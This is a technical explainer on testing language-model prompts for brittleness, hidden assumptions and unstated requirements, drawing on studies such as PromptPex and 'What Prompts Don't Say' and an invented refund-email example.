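# Testing language model prompts for brittleness and hidden assumptions

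## What a prompt's behaviour depends on

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece (a token) at a time. A prompt is the text someone gives it. A person who types a question into a chatbot uses a prompt once and can see straight away whether the answer is any good. Software developers instead write instructions and build them into an application, which sends them to a model thousands of times, each time with a new piece of text attached, such as a customer's message or a contract. Nobody reads most of the outputs. Prompt testing means finding out beforehand where such instructions will fail.

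A prompt that did well in its author's trials can fail in use because it depended on exact wording, happened to suit one model, or left out something important that the author never wrote down. To tell these causes apart, a tester needs some idea of what affects a model's output.

### Instructions, inputs and models

*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool that writes tests for prompts automatically, calls the fixed instructions the *prompt under test*. The changing text is the *input*. OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompt engineering*, likens the two to a function and its arguments in a programming language. For example, a developer can write a function that adds sales tax once, then use it with a different price as the argument each time. But a language model processes the instructions and the input as one continuous stretch of text, with some markers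 or punctuation in between.

A prompt also differs from an ordinary function because its output depends on the model that processes it, whereas a function should give the same answer on any computer that runs it properly. Sharma and colleagues use a prompt that asks for a word's part of speech and includes the instruction "Return only the part of speech tag." OpenAI's gpt-oss usually returns just the tag, but the older gpt-3.5 often puts "Output:" in front of it. A person would hardly notice the difference, but a program that expects "NN" (the tag for a noun) may well stop working if it receives "Output: NN".

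The version of the model matters as well as its name. Companies release dated versions, or snapshots. OpenAI warns that even snapshots within one family can produce different results, so it recommends tying an application to a particular one. If a developer hasn't done this, the company that hosts the model can replace it without any change to the application's code. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance*, a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, that one such update can alter the behaviour of every prompt in an application.

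Then there is chance. At each step the model computes a score for every token it could produce next, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The usual formula gives token *i*, with score *z_i*, the probability

*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*)

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. If one token's score is higher than another's by 1, it is about 2.7 times as likely at *T* = 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at *T* = 0.5, so a lower temperature gives steadier output. Two related settings, top_k and top_p, discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Because of the draw, the same prompt with the same input can produce different outputs on two runs.

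Some models no longer offer these controls. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores all three, though developers can still choose an effort level. A developer who had lowered the temperature to steady an older model would get no benefit from the setting on this one. Such changes are common enough that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists them for developers who are switching, for instance in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

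### Graders

A test also needs a *grader* to decide whether an output passes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes code, model and human graders. A script that looks for an exact string is fast, cheap and perfectly repeatable, but it rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form. People with the right expertise set the standard for the other graders, but they are slow and expensive.

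An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades an output against a description of a good one. Developers often use LLM judges because they can grade free-form text that no script could check. But a judge has its own prompt, so its verdicts depend on that prompt's wording, the model version and the sampling settings, and its instructions can just as easily be incomplete as those in the prompt under test. Anthropic advises checking the judge's verdicts against those of human experts, and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

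A faulty grader can seriously distort a result. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks about reproducing published research. One fault was that the grader marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After researchers fixed this and other faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. Several things changed at once, so the rise can't be attributed to the grader alone, but the first score was plainly a poor measure of the model's ability. Researchers still dispute how much of the sensitivity to wording in published measurements comes from grading errors like this.

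A test result depends on the prompt, the model and the grader together, so finding which of them caused a failure takes further work.

### An invented example

Suppose that a shop wants to sort its mail automatically, and a developer writes this prompt. It is an invention for illustration:

> Read the customer's email below. Decide whether the customer wants a refund and, if so, how much. Answer in JSON with two fields: "refund_requested", which is true or false, and "amount", which is a number.

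JSON is a plain-text format for exchanging data between programs. For the email "The kettle arrived cracked, please refund the $40 I paid", the right output is `{"refund_requested": true, "amount": 40}`, and a second program reads those two values and prepares the payment. The developer tries a few similar emails and everything works, but the prompt's success depends on four unwritten conditions.

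| Unwritten condition | What breaks it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Each email makes one request | "Refund the kettle ($40), and I also want the $10 delivery fee back for the toaster" | 40, 10 and 50 all fit the instructions |
| The email states an amount | "I want my money back" | The output may contain a zero, a blank or an invented price |
| The currency is known | "Please refund the 40 I paid", sent to a shop that sells in dollars and euros | The output has no place for a currency |
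| The output has no text around the JSON | An output that begins "Here is the JSON:" | The second program cannot read it |

The last of the four failures is the least dangerous because the second program reports an error and somebody looks into it. The other three can produce valid JSON with the wrong amount of money in it.

There is a technical remedy for the loud failure, in which the second program cannot read the output. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that restricts the model's output to a declared list of fields and types, called a schema. The second program then always receives JSON it can read, unless the model refuses or the output hits a length limit. The feature does not fix the missing amount and may make that problem worse, because it requires a value in every field, and OpenAI warns that the model may make values up when the input is unrelated to the schema.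 A developer can allow "amount" to be null, JSON's way of writing "no value", and add an instruction about when to use it, but only after noticing that some customers do not name a sum.

### Hidden assumptions

Each of the four conditions is a *hidden assumption*, something the prompt does not state but that must be true for it to work. A hidden assumption can be about the input, the desired output or the model.

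There is a compact formal version in Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, who write about software requirements in general and not about prompts. For a requirement *R*, let *W(R)* be everything that a competent software architect would need to assume or satisfy in order to implement it correctly, and let *E(R)* be the part of this that the text states. The hidden assumptions are what remains:

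*A(R)* = *W(R)* \ *E(R)*

By this definition, a hidden assumption is something the prompt leaves unstated, whereas an ambiguity is wording with conflicting readings and vagueness is imprecise wording. In the refund prompt, "how much" is ambiguous because it could mean the sum the customer names or the sum the customer paid. The currency is a hidden assumption, since the prompt doesn't specify one. The distinction is harder to apply in practice. Singh and colleagues give "quickly" meaning under 200 milliseconds as an example of a hidden assumption, though it looks like vagueness by their own definition. Their tool also stops analysing a sentence if it finds no unclear word, so a tool built that way could miss the unstated currency.

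*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) starts with code that a model has already written. Wu calls an assumption implicit if the prompt does not state it, the code acts on it, and an alternative would satisfy the prompt equally well but make the code behave differently on some input. In one example, the prompt asked for a function that finds two numbers in a list adding up to a target. The model's code returned the positions of the numbers rather than the numbers themselves, and an empty list when no pair existed, though the prompt had asked for neither. Wu's set requires an output to inspect and may change when the model does, whereas a developer can draw up Singh and colleagues' set from the task alone.

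Wu's last condition is close to *underspecification*, which *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes as omitting essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. A *requirement* is one checkable property that outputs should have, such as "gives the currency", whether or not the prompt mentions it.

It is useful to sort hidden assumptions by what they are about, because the remedies differ.

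A prompt can make assumptions about its **inputs**, such as that the text is in English, that it is short enough, or that each message contains one request. Sharma and colleagues found that the part-of-speech prompt didn't specify whether "ice cream" counts as a word. An assumption about inputs isn't always a defect. If an earlier program already splits every email into single requests, the refund prompt can safely rely on that, at least until somebody changes the program.

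Assumptions about **outputs** concern the form of the answer and what should happen when there is no proper answer. Examples include the bare JSON and Wu's empty list, which a program expecting an error message would misread.

Assumptions about the **model** concern its defaults and quirks. The refund prompt doesn't ban introductory remarks, and if the model never added any, the prompt's writer would have no reason to think of banning them. According to Yang and colleagues, whether a model does what the developer left unsaid depends on how its makers post-trained it, meaning the later training that shapes how it follows instructions. These assumptions are probably the hardest to notice, because their only visible sign is a correct output.

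The categories overlap. "Every email states an amount" is about inputs and "the output for a missing amount does not matter" is about outputs, but an email without an amount exposes both. Wu met the same difficulty, as the most contested boundary in that taxonomy was between what code requires of its input and how it signals failure. The shop can either send emails without an amount to a member of staff or add a rule for null, and it does not much matter which category the problem goes under.

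### Brittleness

*Brittleness*, also called prompt sensitivity, is a change in correctness or behaviour caused by a prompt change that should not matter, such as an extra space, a capital letter, a synonym or a different separator between the instructions and the input. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), in a review of earlier work, cites an extreme case in which accuracy differed by 76 points between formats with the same meaning.

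A low score can come from hard inputs as well as from a brittle prompt. Some emails are so garbled that the model gets them wrong under every version of the prompt. The prompt is brittle if the model gets an email right when a blank line precedes it but wrong when a colon does. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates these two sources of error. Deciding which changes to a prompt should not matter also takes some judgement. Replacing "refund" with "money back" should leave the task unchanged, but replacing it with "compensation" may not.

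Brittleness and hidden assumptions can occur separately. Suppose the developer rewords the refund prompt in ten different ways and the amount for "Please refund the 40 I paid" comes out as 40 every time. The prompt is stable, but the shop may still refund 40 euros to a customer who paid 40 dollars, and more rewording would not reveal the problem. Now suppose the developer adds rules for currency, missing amounts, multiple requests and surrounding text, so that nothing important is left unstated, but the prompt fails when a colleague replaces the blank line with a colon. Reading the prompt for gaps would not have revealed this weakness. The two problems sometimes occur together, because an unstated requirement makes the model's behaviour more sensitive to small changes, an effect that Yang and colleagues measured.

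### Why a few successful trials mislead

Developers commonly write a first version of a prompt, try it on a handful of inputs, correct what looks wrong and stop when the outputs look right. One problem is that so few trials can easily miss failures. If a prompt succeeds on a given input with probability *p* and the runs are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p^k*. In Anthropic's example, a prompt with a 75% success rate passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³). Small samples can also miss rare inputs. If one email in fifty contains two requests, a random batch of twenty will contain no such email about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

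More trials reduce that problem only if the test inputs resemble real ones. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) defines a resilient prompt as one that gives high-quality responses "across the full breadth of possible inputs", and Anthropic advises matching test cases to real use and including edge cases. An author's own trials seldom do either. The person who wrote the refund prompt was picturing a certain kind of email and will tend to invent test emails like it, in the same language, with one complaint and an amount with a dollar sign.

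Some requirements are easy to miss even with realistic inputs. Yang and colleagues give examples from a travel assistant. A reminder about visas matters only for trips abroad, so tests that use only domestic trips will never show that it is missing. The assistant may rarely suggest a dangerous activity, but doing so is still serious. It is also hard to judge by glancing at the output whether the suggested sights are close to one another.

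A good result can also become outdated, since the model behind the prompt may change. Badagi and colleagues treat a single passing run as weak evidence, and consistently high scores over many inputs and several weeks as strong evidence. Even the strong evidence depends on the grader, who in informal trials is usually the prompt's author and knows what the prompt was supposed to mean. An author who was thinking of dollars is unlikely to notice that an output of "40" is missing the currency.

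## Finding requirements the prompt leaves out

The easiest way to look for a missing requirement is to read the prompt without running it. Any findings are then about the prompt alone, because no model output or grader is involved. But people notice what a text contains far more easily than what it lacks. Checklists, programs that scan the text, and second models that review it can help a little.

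### Checklists of known defects

*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts 27 kinds of recurring prompt defect into six groups, drawing on research papers and the prompting guidelines of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It gives an example, the likely effect and a remedy for each kind.

| Group | An example of a defect |
|---|---|
| Specification and intent | "Generate test cases", with nothing about their format or scope |
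| Input and content | The prompt states something false about the code it asks the model to handle |
| Structure and formatting | A code block opens and never closes |
| Context and memory | An early instruction drops out of a long conversation |
| Performance and efficiency | The prompt gives ten worked examples where none are needed |
| Maintainability and engineering | A team corrects one copy of a prompt and forgets another |

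Several of these groups include omissions. Missing success criteria come under specification, an undefined output format under structure, missing background information under context, and a missing length limit under performance. Anyone using the list to look for gaps therefore has to go through most of it. The list is also general by design, so the shop's developer could use it as a reminder to state constraints but wouldn't learn from it that currency is one of them. Tian and colleagues didn't count how often each defect occurs, so the list doesn't show where to look first.

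Checking the text of a prompt is enough to find problems such as an unclosed code block. But whether a model will lose track of an early instruction depends on the model, so only running the prompt on the model it is meant for can show it.

### Rule-based checkers

A linter, a program that checks text without running it, can detect some defects. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) applies a linter called PromptLint to 407 system prompts, the standing instructions a deployed model receives before a user's first message. The prompts came from 62 companies, mostly through leaks and reconstructions, so some may be incomplete.

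PromptLint's rule against long sentences fired on 95% of the prompts. Its rule against vague quantifiers fired on 87%, the one against inconsistent terminology on 81%, and the one against weak or passive phrasing on 78%. Patsakis and colleagues take this as support for their view that commercial prompts are poorly maintained, which may be true. But a warning that fires on nearly everything can't separate good prompts from bad ones, as Bayes' rule shows:

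P(defective | warning) = P(warning | defective) × P(defective) / P(warning) ≤ P(defective) / 0.95

If half of all prompts are defective, a warning from the long-sentence rule would raise the probability of a defect to only about 53%, even if the rule caught every defective prompt. A warning from the rule that fires on 78% of prompts could raise it to at most 64%.

The number of long-sentence warnings had a correlation of 0.99 with the length of the prompt, so a developer could learn as much from the word count. The rule and a second program also divided prompts into sentences differently, because prompts are full of lists, code and markup.

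Even a rule that rarely fires can be unreliable. PromptLint's rule for passwords and other secrets fired on only four prompts, and all four contained instructions for handling secrets rather than actual secrets. The researchers' own detector found that 286 of the prompts ask for both brevity and thoroughness. These requests don't necessarily conflict, since a prompt can ask for short chat replies and thorough reports.

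*Requirements smells* are surface signs of a badly written requirement, such as vague words. According to *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts* (2025), it is unclear how the linguistic quality of a prompt affects performance, so acting on style warnings may not improve a model's output. Rules about sentence length or passive verbs also can't detect a missing requirement, such as which currency to use.

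### A stricter language for prompts

A linter can do more if the prompt follows a fixed grammar. In *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed CNL-P, a restricted form of English in which the prompt writer declares the model's role, the constraints, the data types and the steps of the task in marked blocks. Their linter converts the prompt into a tree of its parts and checks each value against its declared type. In one test case, the prompt passed the region "JP" to a service that accepted only US, CA, AU, UK and IN. The linter found the error, which GPT-4o missed in repeated attempts.

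Xing and colleagues tested the linter on a small set of 47 faulty prompts. To create them, they derived 14 types of test from the errors that compilers catch in ordinary code, wrote three error templates by hand, and had GPT-4o apply the templates. The linter correctly diagnosed all 47 prompts. GPT-4o correctly diagnosed 36 (76.6%) and also reported errors that did not exist.

The same team designed the language, the linter and the errors, so the perfect score shows that the linter applies its rules correctly, but not how many faults in real prompts those rules cover. If the refund prompt declared "amount" as a number, a linter of this kind would accept it, even though the currency was still missing. Declaring a type for each value might lead a prompt writer to think about units, but Xing and colleagues did not test that.

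### Asking a model to review the prompt

A developer can ask a language model to list a prompt's contradictions, ambiguities and gaps. The results depend on the reviewing model as well as the prompt.

In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) asked a series of models to read the system prompts of three coding agents, which are programs that use a model to write and edit software, and note anything interesting. The models produced 152 findings for about 27 cents, but Mason did not record whether each finding was right, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The models also did not confirm one another's findings, because each had instructions not to repeat earlier ones.

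When a conversation with Google's Gemini CLI grows too long, the agent condenses it into a summary with fixed fields. A separate feature lets users save preferences, but the summary has no field for them, so by Mason's reading the preferences disappear. Each part of the prompt looks fine by itself, and a reader would notice the omission only by reading the two together.

Mason also divided the prompt of Anthropic's Claude Code into 56 blocks, checked pairs of blocks against five rules, and found 21 problems. Four were outright contradictions, such as an order to "ALWAYS use" a to-do tool and an order never to use it when saving code. Mason judged that a program could have found 20 of the 21 problems without a language model, but only after a person had labelled each block with its topic and whether it commands or forbids something.

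Contradictions are relatively easy for models to find because both halves are in the text. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted conflicts in 100 instructions for *ConInstruct*, such as a request for an email of exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached an F1 score of 87.3% at detecting whether an instruction contained a conflict. F1 combines the share of real conflicts found with the share of warnings that are right. Always answering "yes" would score about 67% if half the instructions had conflicts.

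But when the researchers just gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet the conflicting instructions to carry out, it mentioned the conflict in only 45% of cases. GPT-4o proceeded without mentioning it in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. Normal-looking output is therefore poor evidence that a prompt is consistent, and a developer who wants to check has to ask the model about conflicts separately.

Models have done worse at spotting ambiguity. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 programming tasks, then asked models whether each description was clear or ambiguous. On one part of the set, Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the descriptions that contained an ambiguous word, but only 50.8% of all the descriptions it flagged were ambiguous. That part had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous descriptions, so Claude 3.5 must also have flagged about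 94% of the clear ones, the same weakness as PromptLint's long-sentence rule.

The models in that experiment date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may be better. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5.1 found 87.8% of the ambiguities planted in business tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 95.6%. But the researchers had told the models that each task contained exactly three ambiguities, so the test couldn't measure how often they would wrongly flag a clear prompt as ambiguous.

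Yang, Hu and colleagues define ambiguity in a way that could help with false alarms. A requirement is ambiguous only if two plausible readings give different outputs for at least one input:

∃ *x* such that *F_I*(*x*) ≠ *F_I′*(*x*)

Here *I* and *I′* are the two readings and *F_I*(*x*) is the output that reading *I* calls for on input *x*. For every ambiguity the reviewing model reports, a developer can ask it to supply an input on which the two outputs differ. In the refund prompt, "how much" passes this check because if a customer paid $40 and asks for $30 back, one reading gives 30 and the other gives 40. If the model can't produce such an input, the developer can probably ignore the warning.

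Running a prompt several times and checking whether the outputs disagree is an unreliable way to find missing requirements. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this method on short Python tasks with details removed. Removing details made outputs vary more on average, but for 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test set, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved identically because the model kept to one interpretation. Outputs can also vary when the question is clear but the model doesn't know the answer, as *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) points out.

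### Three ways to draw up a list of requirements

A developer can work out what the outputs should be like and then check which of those requirements the prompt states, instead of looking for faults in the prompt itself. Software engineers call this *requirements elicitation*. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang and colleagues did this for three tasks (giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code) and then measured what happens when a prompt leaves requirements out.

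They began with existing prompts for the same tasks, published by Anthropic, Google and others, and had GPT-4o extract the requirements. These were requirements that other developers had already thought worth writing down, such as a ban on special characters in product descriptions.

For **brainstorming**, they asked GPT-4o to act as a requirements engineer and think of behaviour that users would be annoyed to find missing, such as a warning.

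For error analysis, the researchers ran the prompts on three smaller models, then asked GPT-4o to criticise the outputs and suggest requirements that would have prevented the problems.

The researchers removed near-duplicates and requirements that were too specific, then had three people choose the ones they considered important for each task. They kept every requirement that at least one person chose, on the grounds that different people reasonably want different things. This left 20 requirements per task, or 60 in total, with 25 from error analysis, 21 from existing prompts and 14 from brainstorming.

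Of the 60 requirements, 24 were conditional, meaning they apply only to some inputs. A reminder about visas is one example. Only three of the 24 came from existing prompts, so a developer who copies requirements from other people's prompts will probably miss most of the special cases.

Each requirement also needed a grader, which Yang and colleagues call a validator. One model wrote either a short script or a step-by-step plan for checking the requirement, and a second model carried out the plans. A person reviewed 1,095 verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them.

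To measure the effect of leaving a requirement out, the researchers wrote 20 prompts per task, each stating ten of the 20 requirements. The first prompt stated requirements 1 to 10, the second 2 to 11, and so on, returning to 1 after 20. Each requirement therefore appeared in exactly half the prompts, and all the prompts were equally demanding. They ran the prompts on Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini.

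### What happens to unstated requirements

When a prompt did not state a requirement, compliance with it was on average 22.6 percentage points lower, and 93.1 points lower in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of the combinations of requirement, prompt and model, the outputs met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Leaving out a requirement may therefore make no difference, or it may mean that the model almost never meets it.

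| Kind of requirement | Share of unstated cases with at least 98% compliance |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| Applies only to some inputs | 22.9% |
| From existing prompts | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 40.0% |
| From error analysis | 21.5% |
| All | 41.1% |

Format requirements had the highest rate, 70.7%, probably because many tasks share them and companies train their models to meet them. That figure is not very reliable, though, because only five of the 60 requirements concerned format. The figure for error analysis is low partly because the method looks for things that models get wrong.

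Scores on conditional requirements were low, and they somewhat overstate performance, because the grader counted a requirement as met when it did not apply to an input. For example, if one travel question in five involves a foreign trip and the model never mentions visas, it would still score 80% on the visa requirement, despite failing every traveller who needed the reminder.

Yang and colleagues took requirements from existing prompts and found that models often met them even when the prompt left them out. Developers seem to write many instructions for things the model would do anyway.

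Compliance with unstated requirements also varied more between prompts, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Whether a model met an unstated requirement often depended on which other requirements the prompt included. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) likewise argues that underspecified prompts account for a significant part of the sensitivity to wording that researchers have measured.

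Updating a model can make it less likely to meet requirements the prompt leaves out. Yang and colleagues ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most results stayed about the same or improved, but compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. At that rate, a developer who relies on 20 unstated requirements should expect compliance with about one of them to fall that much in an update. For example, GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim.

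The researchers think this happens because companies train each new version to follow instructions better, which helps with whatever the prompt states, while the model's other habits can change in any direction. This is plausible, but the experiment compared outputs and did not examine how the companies trained the models. The practical difficulty is that a developer who never wrote a requirement down probably has no test for it either.

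### Why stating everything is no cure

Putting every requirement into one prompt can reduce how reliably models follow them. Yang and colleagues also tested prompts that stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 requirements. When a prompt stated only one, the models complied 98.7% of the time. With 19, average compliance was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, so a typical GPT-4o output failed about three of the 19 requirements and a typical Llama output failed about four.

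In about 11% of pairs of requirements, stating one lowered compliance with the other by more than 5 points. For instance, asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow made the models less likely to describe how the code handled errors. But GPT-4o's compliance with "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3 points in the long prompts even though no other instruction obviously conflicted with it. The researchers attributed this drop to the model's limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

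Extra detail can hurt in other ways. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) took problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming exercises, and made the descriptions vaguer or removed details. For 47 problems, at least two models went from failing to succeeding, and none went from succeeding to failing. The original descriptions of those problems apparently contained something misleading. Such cases are exceptions, and a developer can't tell in advance which detail is harmful.

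A developer therefore has to leave some requirements out, preferably ones the model already meets, which vary from model to model. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a complete list of requirements separately from the prompt and testing all of them, stated or not, whenever the prompt or the model changes. The shop could leave "no text around the JSON" out of its prompt as long as a test confirms that the model never adds any.

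### Choosing what to state

Prompt optimisers are programs that rewrite a prompt to improve its results. Yang and colleagues first tried two ordinary ones on their longest prompts, using Llama 3.3. OpenAI's optimiser rewrites the prompt without running it. COPRO, part of the DSPy toolkit, generates new versions, runs them and uses the scores to generate better ones. On average, the two optimisers raised scores by 2.8 points on two of the tasks and lowered them by 1.1 points on travel advice.

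The researchers then built two optimisers that use the list of requirements. One, COPRO-R, works like COPRO but scores prompts by average compliance with every requirement on the list, whether or not the prompt states it. This gained 5.8 points on average. The better prompts grouped related requirements, ordered them more logically and sometimes dropped a few.

The other optimiser keeps the wording and chooses which requirements to include. With 19 requirements there are 524,288 possible combinations, so it tries a few, uses their scores to estimate which requirements help, and chooses the next combinations accordingly (a method called Bayesian optimisation). It gained 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The two optimisers gained an average of 4.8 points.

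These gains are modest and uneven, since neither optimiser improved travel advice by as much as one point. The researchers used the same graders to guide the search and mark the final results, so some of the improvement may come from prompts that suit the graders rather than meet the requirements better. COPRO-R also had the advantage of higher spending than ordinary COPRO, because checking every requirement separately costs more. When the researchers spent $5 per run on each for the code task, ordinary COPRO came within 0.2 points of COPRO-R but took 2.8 times as long, so the main benefit of the requirements, at least for that task, was speed.

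### Later evidence

Most of the models Yang and colleagues tested date from 2024, and o3-mini came out in early 2025. Developers in late 2026 use much more capable models, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. More capable models should handle longer lists of requirements and meet more of them without being asked. The study's results suggest the latter, since o3-mini did somewhat better than Llama 3.3 on unstated requirements.

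The same researchers later repeated the work on two more tasks, health advice and lesson planning, and reported that the results also held for a newer reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Measure | First three tasks | Two later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated cases with at least 98% compliance | 41.1% | 25.1% |
| Unstated requirements that regressed sharply after an update | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Compliance with one stated requirement | 98.7% | 95.0% |
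| Compliance with 19 stated requirements | 79.7% to 85.0% | 78.5% |

The pattern is the same in the later tasks, where unstated requirements again regress about twice as often as stated ones (4.3% against 2.3%). But the share of unstated requirements that models met anyway fell from 41.1% to 25.1%, so that share evidently depends a lot on the task and on who wrote the list of requirements.

Two 2026 papers from other groups, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* and *Instruction Capacity*, concern the decline in compliance as instructions accumulate, so the problem persists in newer models. The finding about model updates most needs independent replication, because it rests on six versions of two model families.

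### Requirements nobody thinks of

Elicitation lists only the requirements that a person or model suggests. Existing prompts contain what earlier developers noticed. Error analysis reveals only the failures that the test inputs trigger and the critic detects. PromptPex, the test-writing tool from Sharma and colleagues, derives its rules from the prompt, so it too starts from what the author wrote.

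The instructions for brainstorming also limit which requirements a model suggests. Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid unrealistic edge cases and to suggest only requirements that were objective and measurable. This makes the list testable but excludes some things that users care about. Models may miss some kinds of requirements even without such instructions. In *ReqElicitGym* (2026), models interviewed simulated users about the software they wanted. The models uncovered a fair number of unstated wishes about content and interaction but, in nearly every setting, less than 1% of those about visual style.

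A model can also invent requirements that nobody has. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) found that its tool sometimes suggested automating work that a company had already automated, because it misread a speaker who said "right?" only to seek confirmation. The paper advises treating inferred requirements as ideas for experts to check.

People can also discover a requirement by seeing an output that breaks it, and Yang and colleagues give a formula for how long this takes. Let *p_r* be the probability that the requirement applies to an input, *p_v* the probability that the output then violates it, and *p_n* the probability that the person reading the output notices. If the inputs are independent, the number of outputs someone must read to discover the requirement with probability *p_s* is

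*N* = log(1 − *p_s*) / log(1 − *p_r* *p_v* *p_n*)

In one example, a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model violates it on half of those, and the reader notices every violation. The reader must read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of discovering the requirement.

The last probability matters most for the refund prompt. Suppose that 5% of emails come from customers who paid in euros and didn't say so, and that the output never gives a currency. If the developer, who thinks in dollars, has a 1% chance of noticing the missing currency in each of these cases, *N* is about 6,000. If a bookkeeper who handles the shop's euro payments reads the outputs instead and has a 90% chance, *N* is 66. A reader who would never notice it won't find the problem by reading more outputs.

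## Generating a test suite from the prompt

A list of requirements is useful only once somebody runs the prompt on some inputs and checks the outputs against the list. A language model can write a hundred customer emails as test inputs in a couple of minutes, but working out the right output for each email takes much longer.

Software testers call a source of right answers an *oracle*, and the lack of one the oracle problem. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) observes that ordinary testing assumes deterministic programs and well-defined oracles, and that machine learning systems violate both assumptions. For the refund prompt, a bookkeeper could read a hundred emails and write down the right amounts in an afternoon. But a prompt that makes paragraphs easier to read has many acceptable outputs, so nobody could write down a single right one.

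### Compliance and correctness

A tester who doesn't have the right answers can still check whether an output is *compliant*, meaning that it obeys the rules in the prompt. This is weaker than checking whether the output is *correct*, meaning that it is the right answer for its input.

The part-of-speech prompt contains a sentence, a word from it, and an instruction to return only the word's tag from a fixed list. For "quick" in "quick brown fox", the output "JJ" (the tag for an adjective) is compliant and correct. "NN" is compliant but wrong, because "quick" isn't a noun here. "JJ, because it describes the fox" is correct but not compliant, because it includes more than the tag.

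Compliance is easier to check because the rules are the same for every input, so one grader can handle the whole suite. But a prompt whose outputs comply fully may still do its job badly. For example, if the customer paid $40 for the kettle and the output gives the amount as 400, the output still complies with every instruction in the refund prompt.

### How PromptPex builds a suite

PromptPex, the tool from Sharma and colleagues, writes compliance tests automatically, using a language model at each step.

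Test generation begins with an *input specification*, a short description of what counts as a valid input. For the part-of-speech prompt, the specification was a sentence in natural language and a single word from that sentence. The model that extracts this specification is instructed to treat special cases as valid inputs. Otherwise it might exclude words that fit none of the tags, even though the prompt specifies an answer for them ("Unknown").

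Next come the *output rules*. The model found four:

- The output is only the tag, with no additional text or formatting.
- If a listed tag fits the word, the output is that tag.
- If no listed tag fits, the output is "Unknown".
- If tagging is impossible for any reason, the output is "CantAnswer".

The tool then writes the opposite of each rule. The opposite of "only the tag" is "the tag together with the name of the part of speech". These inverse rules describe what a failure would look like, which helps the model write inputs that might cause one. The tool never adds them to the prompt under test. PromptPex used one inverse rule to produce a test about the word "Play", which can be a noun or a verb, so a model might return two tags instead of one.

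For every rule and every inverse, a model writes test inputs that fit the input specification and gives a reason for each. In one test, the word to tag is "such" in "This is such a unique perspective". Because each test belongs to a rule, a developer who drops a rule can drop its tests too.

Finally, PromptPex runs the tests on several models and passes each output to an LLM judge, along with the prompt under test. The judge decides whether the output complies with the prompt and explains why. It does not receive the test input and is instructed to skip any rule it can't check without that input.

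A developer can edit the input specification and the rules before the tool writes any tests. The shop's developer, for instance, could add "the output names a currency". GitHub's *Models CLI now auto-generates test cases and an evaluator* (2025) describes a command that runs the whole procedure and accepts extra instructions for each step. GitHub presents inverse rules as a way to test prompts with invalid inputs, whereas Sharma and colleagues use them to find difficult inputs that are still valid. Anyone using the command should therefore read some of the generated inputs before trusting the results.

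### Assumptions that extraction exposes

The extracted lists can be useful before any test runs, because the model has to resolve ambiguities in the prompt to produce them. The part-of-speech prompt contains the phrase "a word", which the model changed to "a single word", excluding "ice cream". If compound words turn up in use, the output will probably be "Unknown" or "CantAnswer". The developer may be happy with that, but can now make the choice deliberately.

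"Return only the part of speech tag" can also be read two ways. It can forbid everything except the tag, or it can mean "give the tag and not the full name", which would allow an explanation. Even gpt-oss, the most effective model in the tests, sometimes added its reasoning. Sharma and colleagues think the extracted rule still permits an explanation, although most people would probably read "without any additional text" as forbidding one. A developer can remove the ambiguity by adding "Do not explain your choice".

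When a model makes mistakes extracting requirements from a prompt, the prompt's wording may be unclear. One prompt told a model to expand a user's description of a picture into a more detailed description for an image generator, and it used similar language for both texts. The model extracting the requirements listed the English-language requirement under the inputs, although it applied to the output. It could have made that mistake even with a clear prompt, but the developer can check by rereading one sentence.

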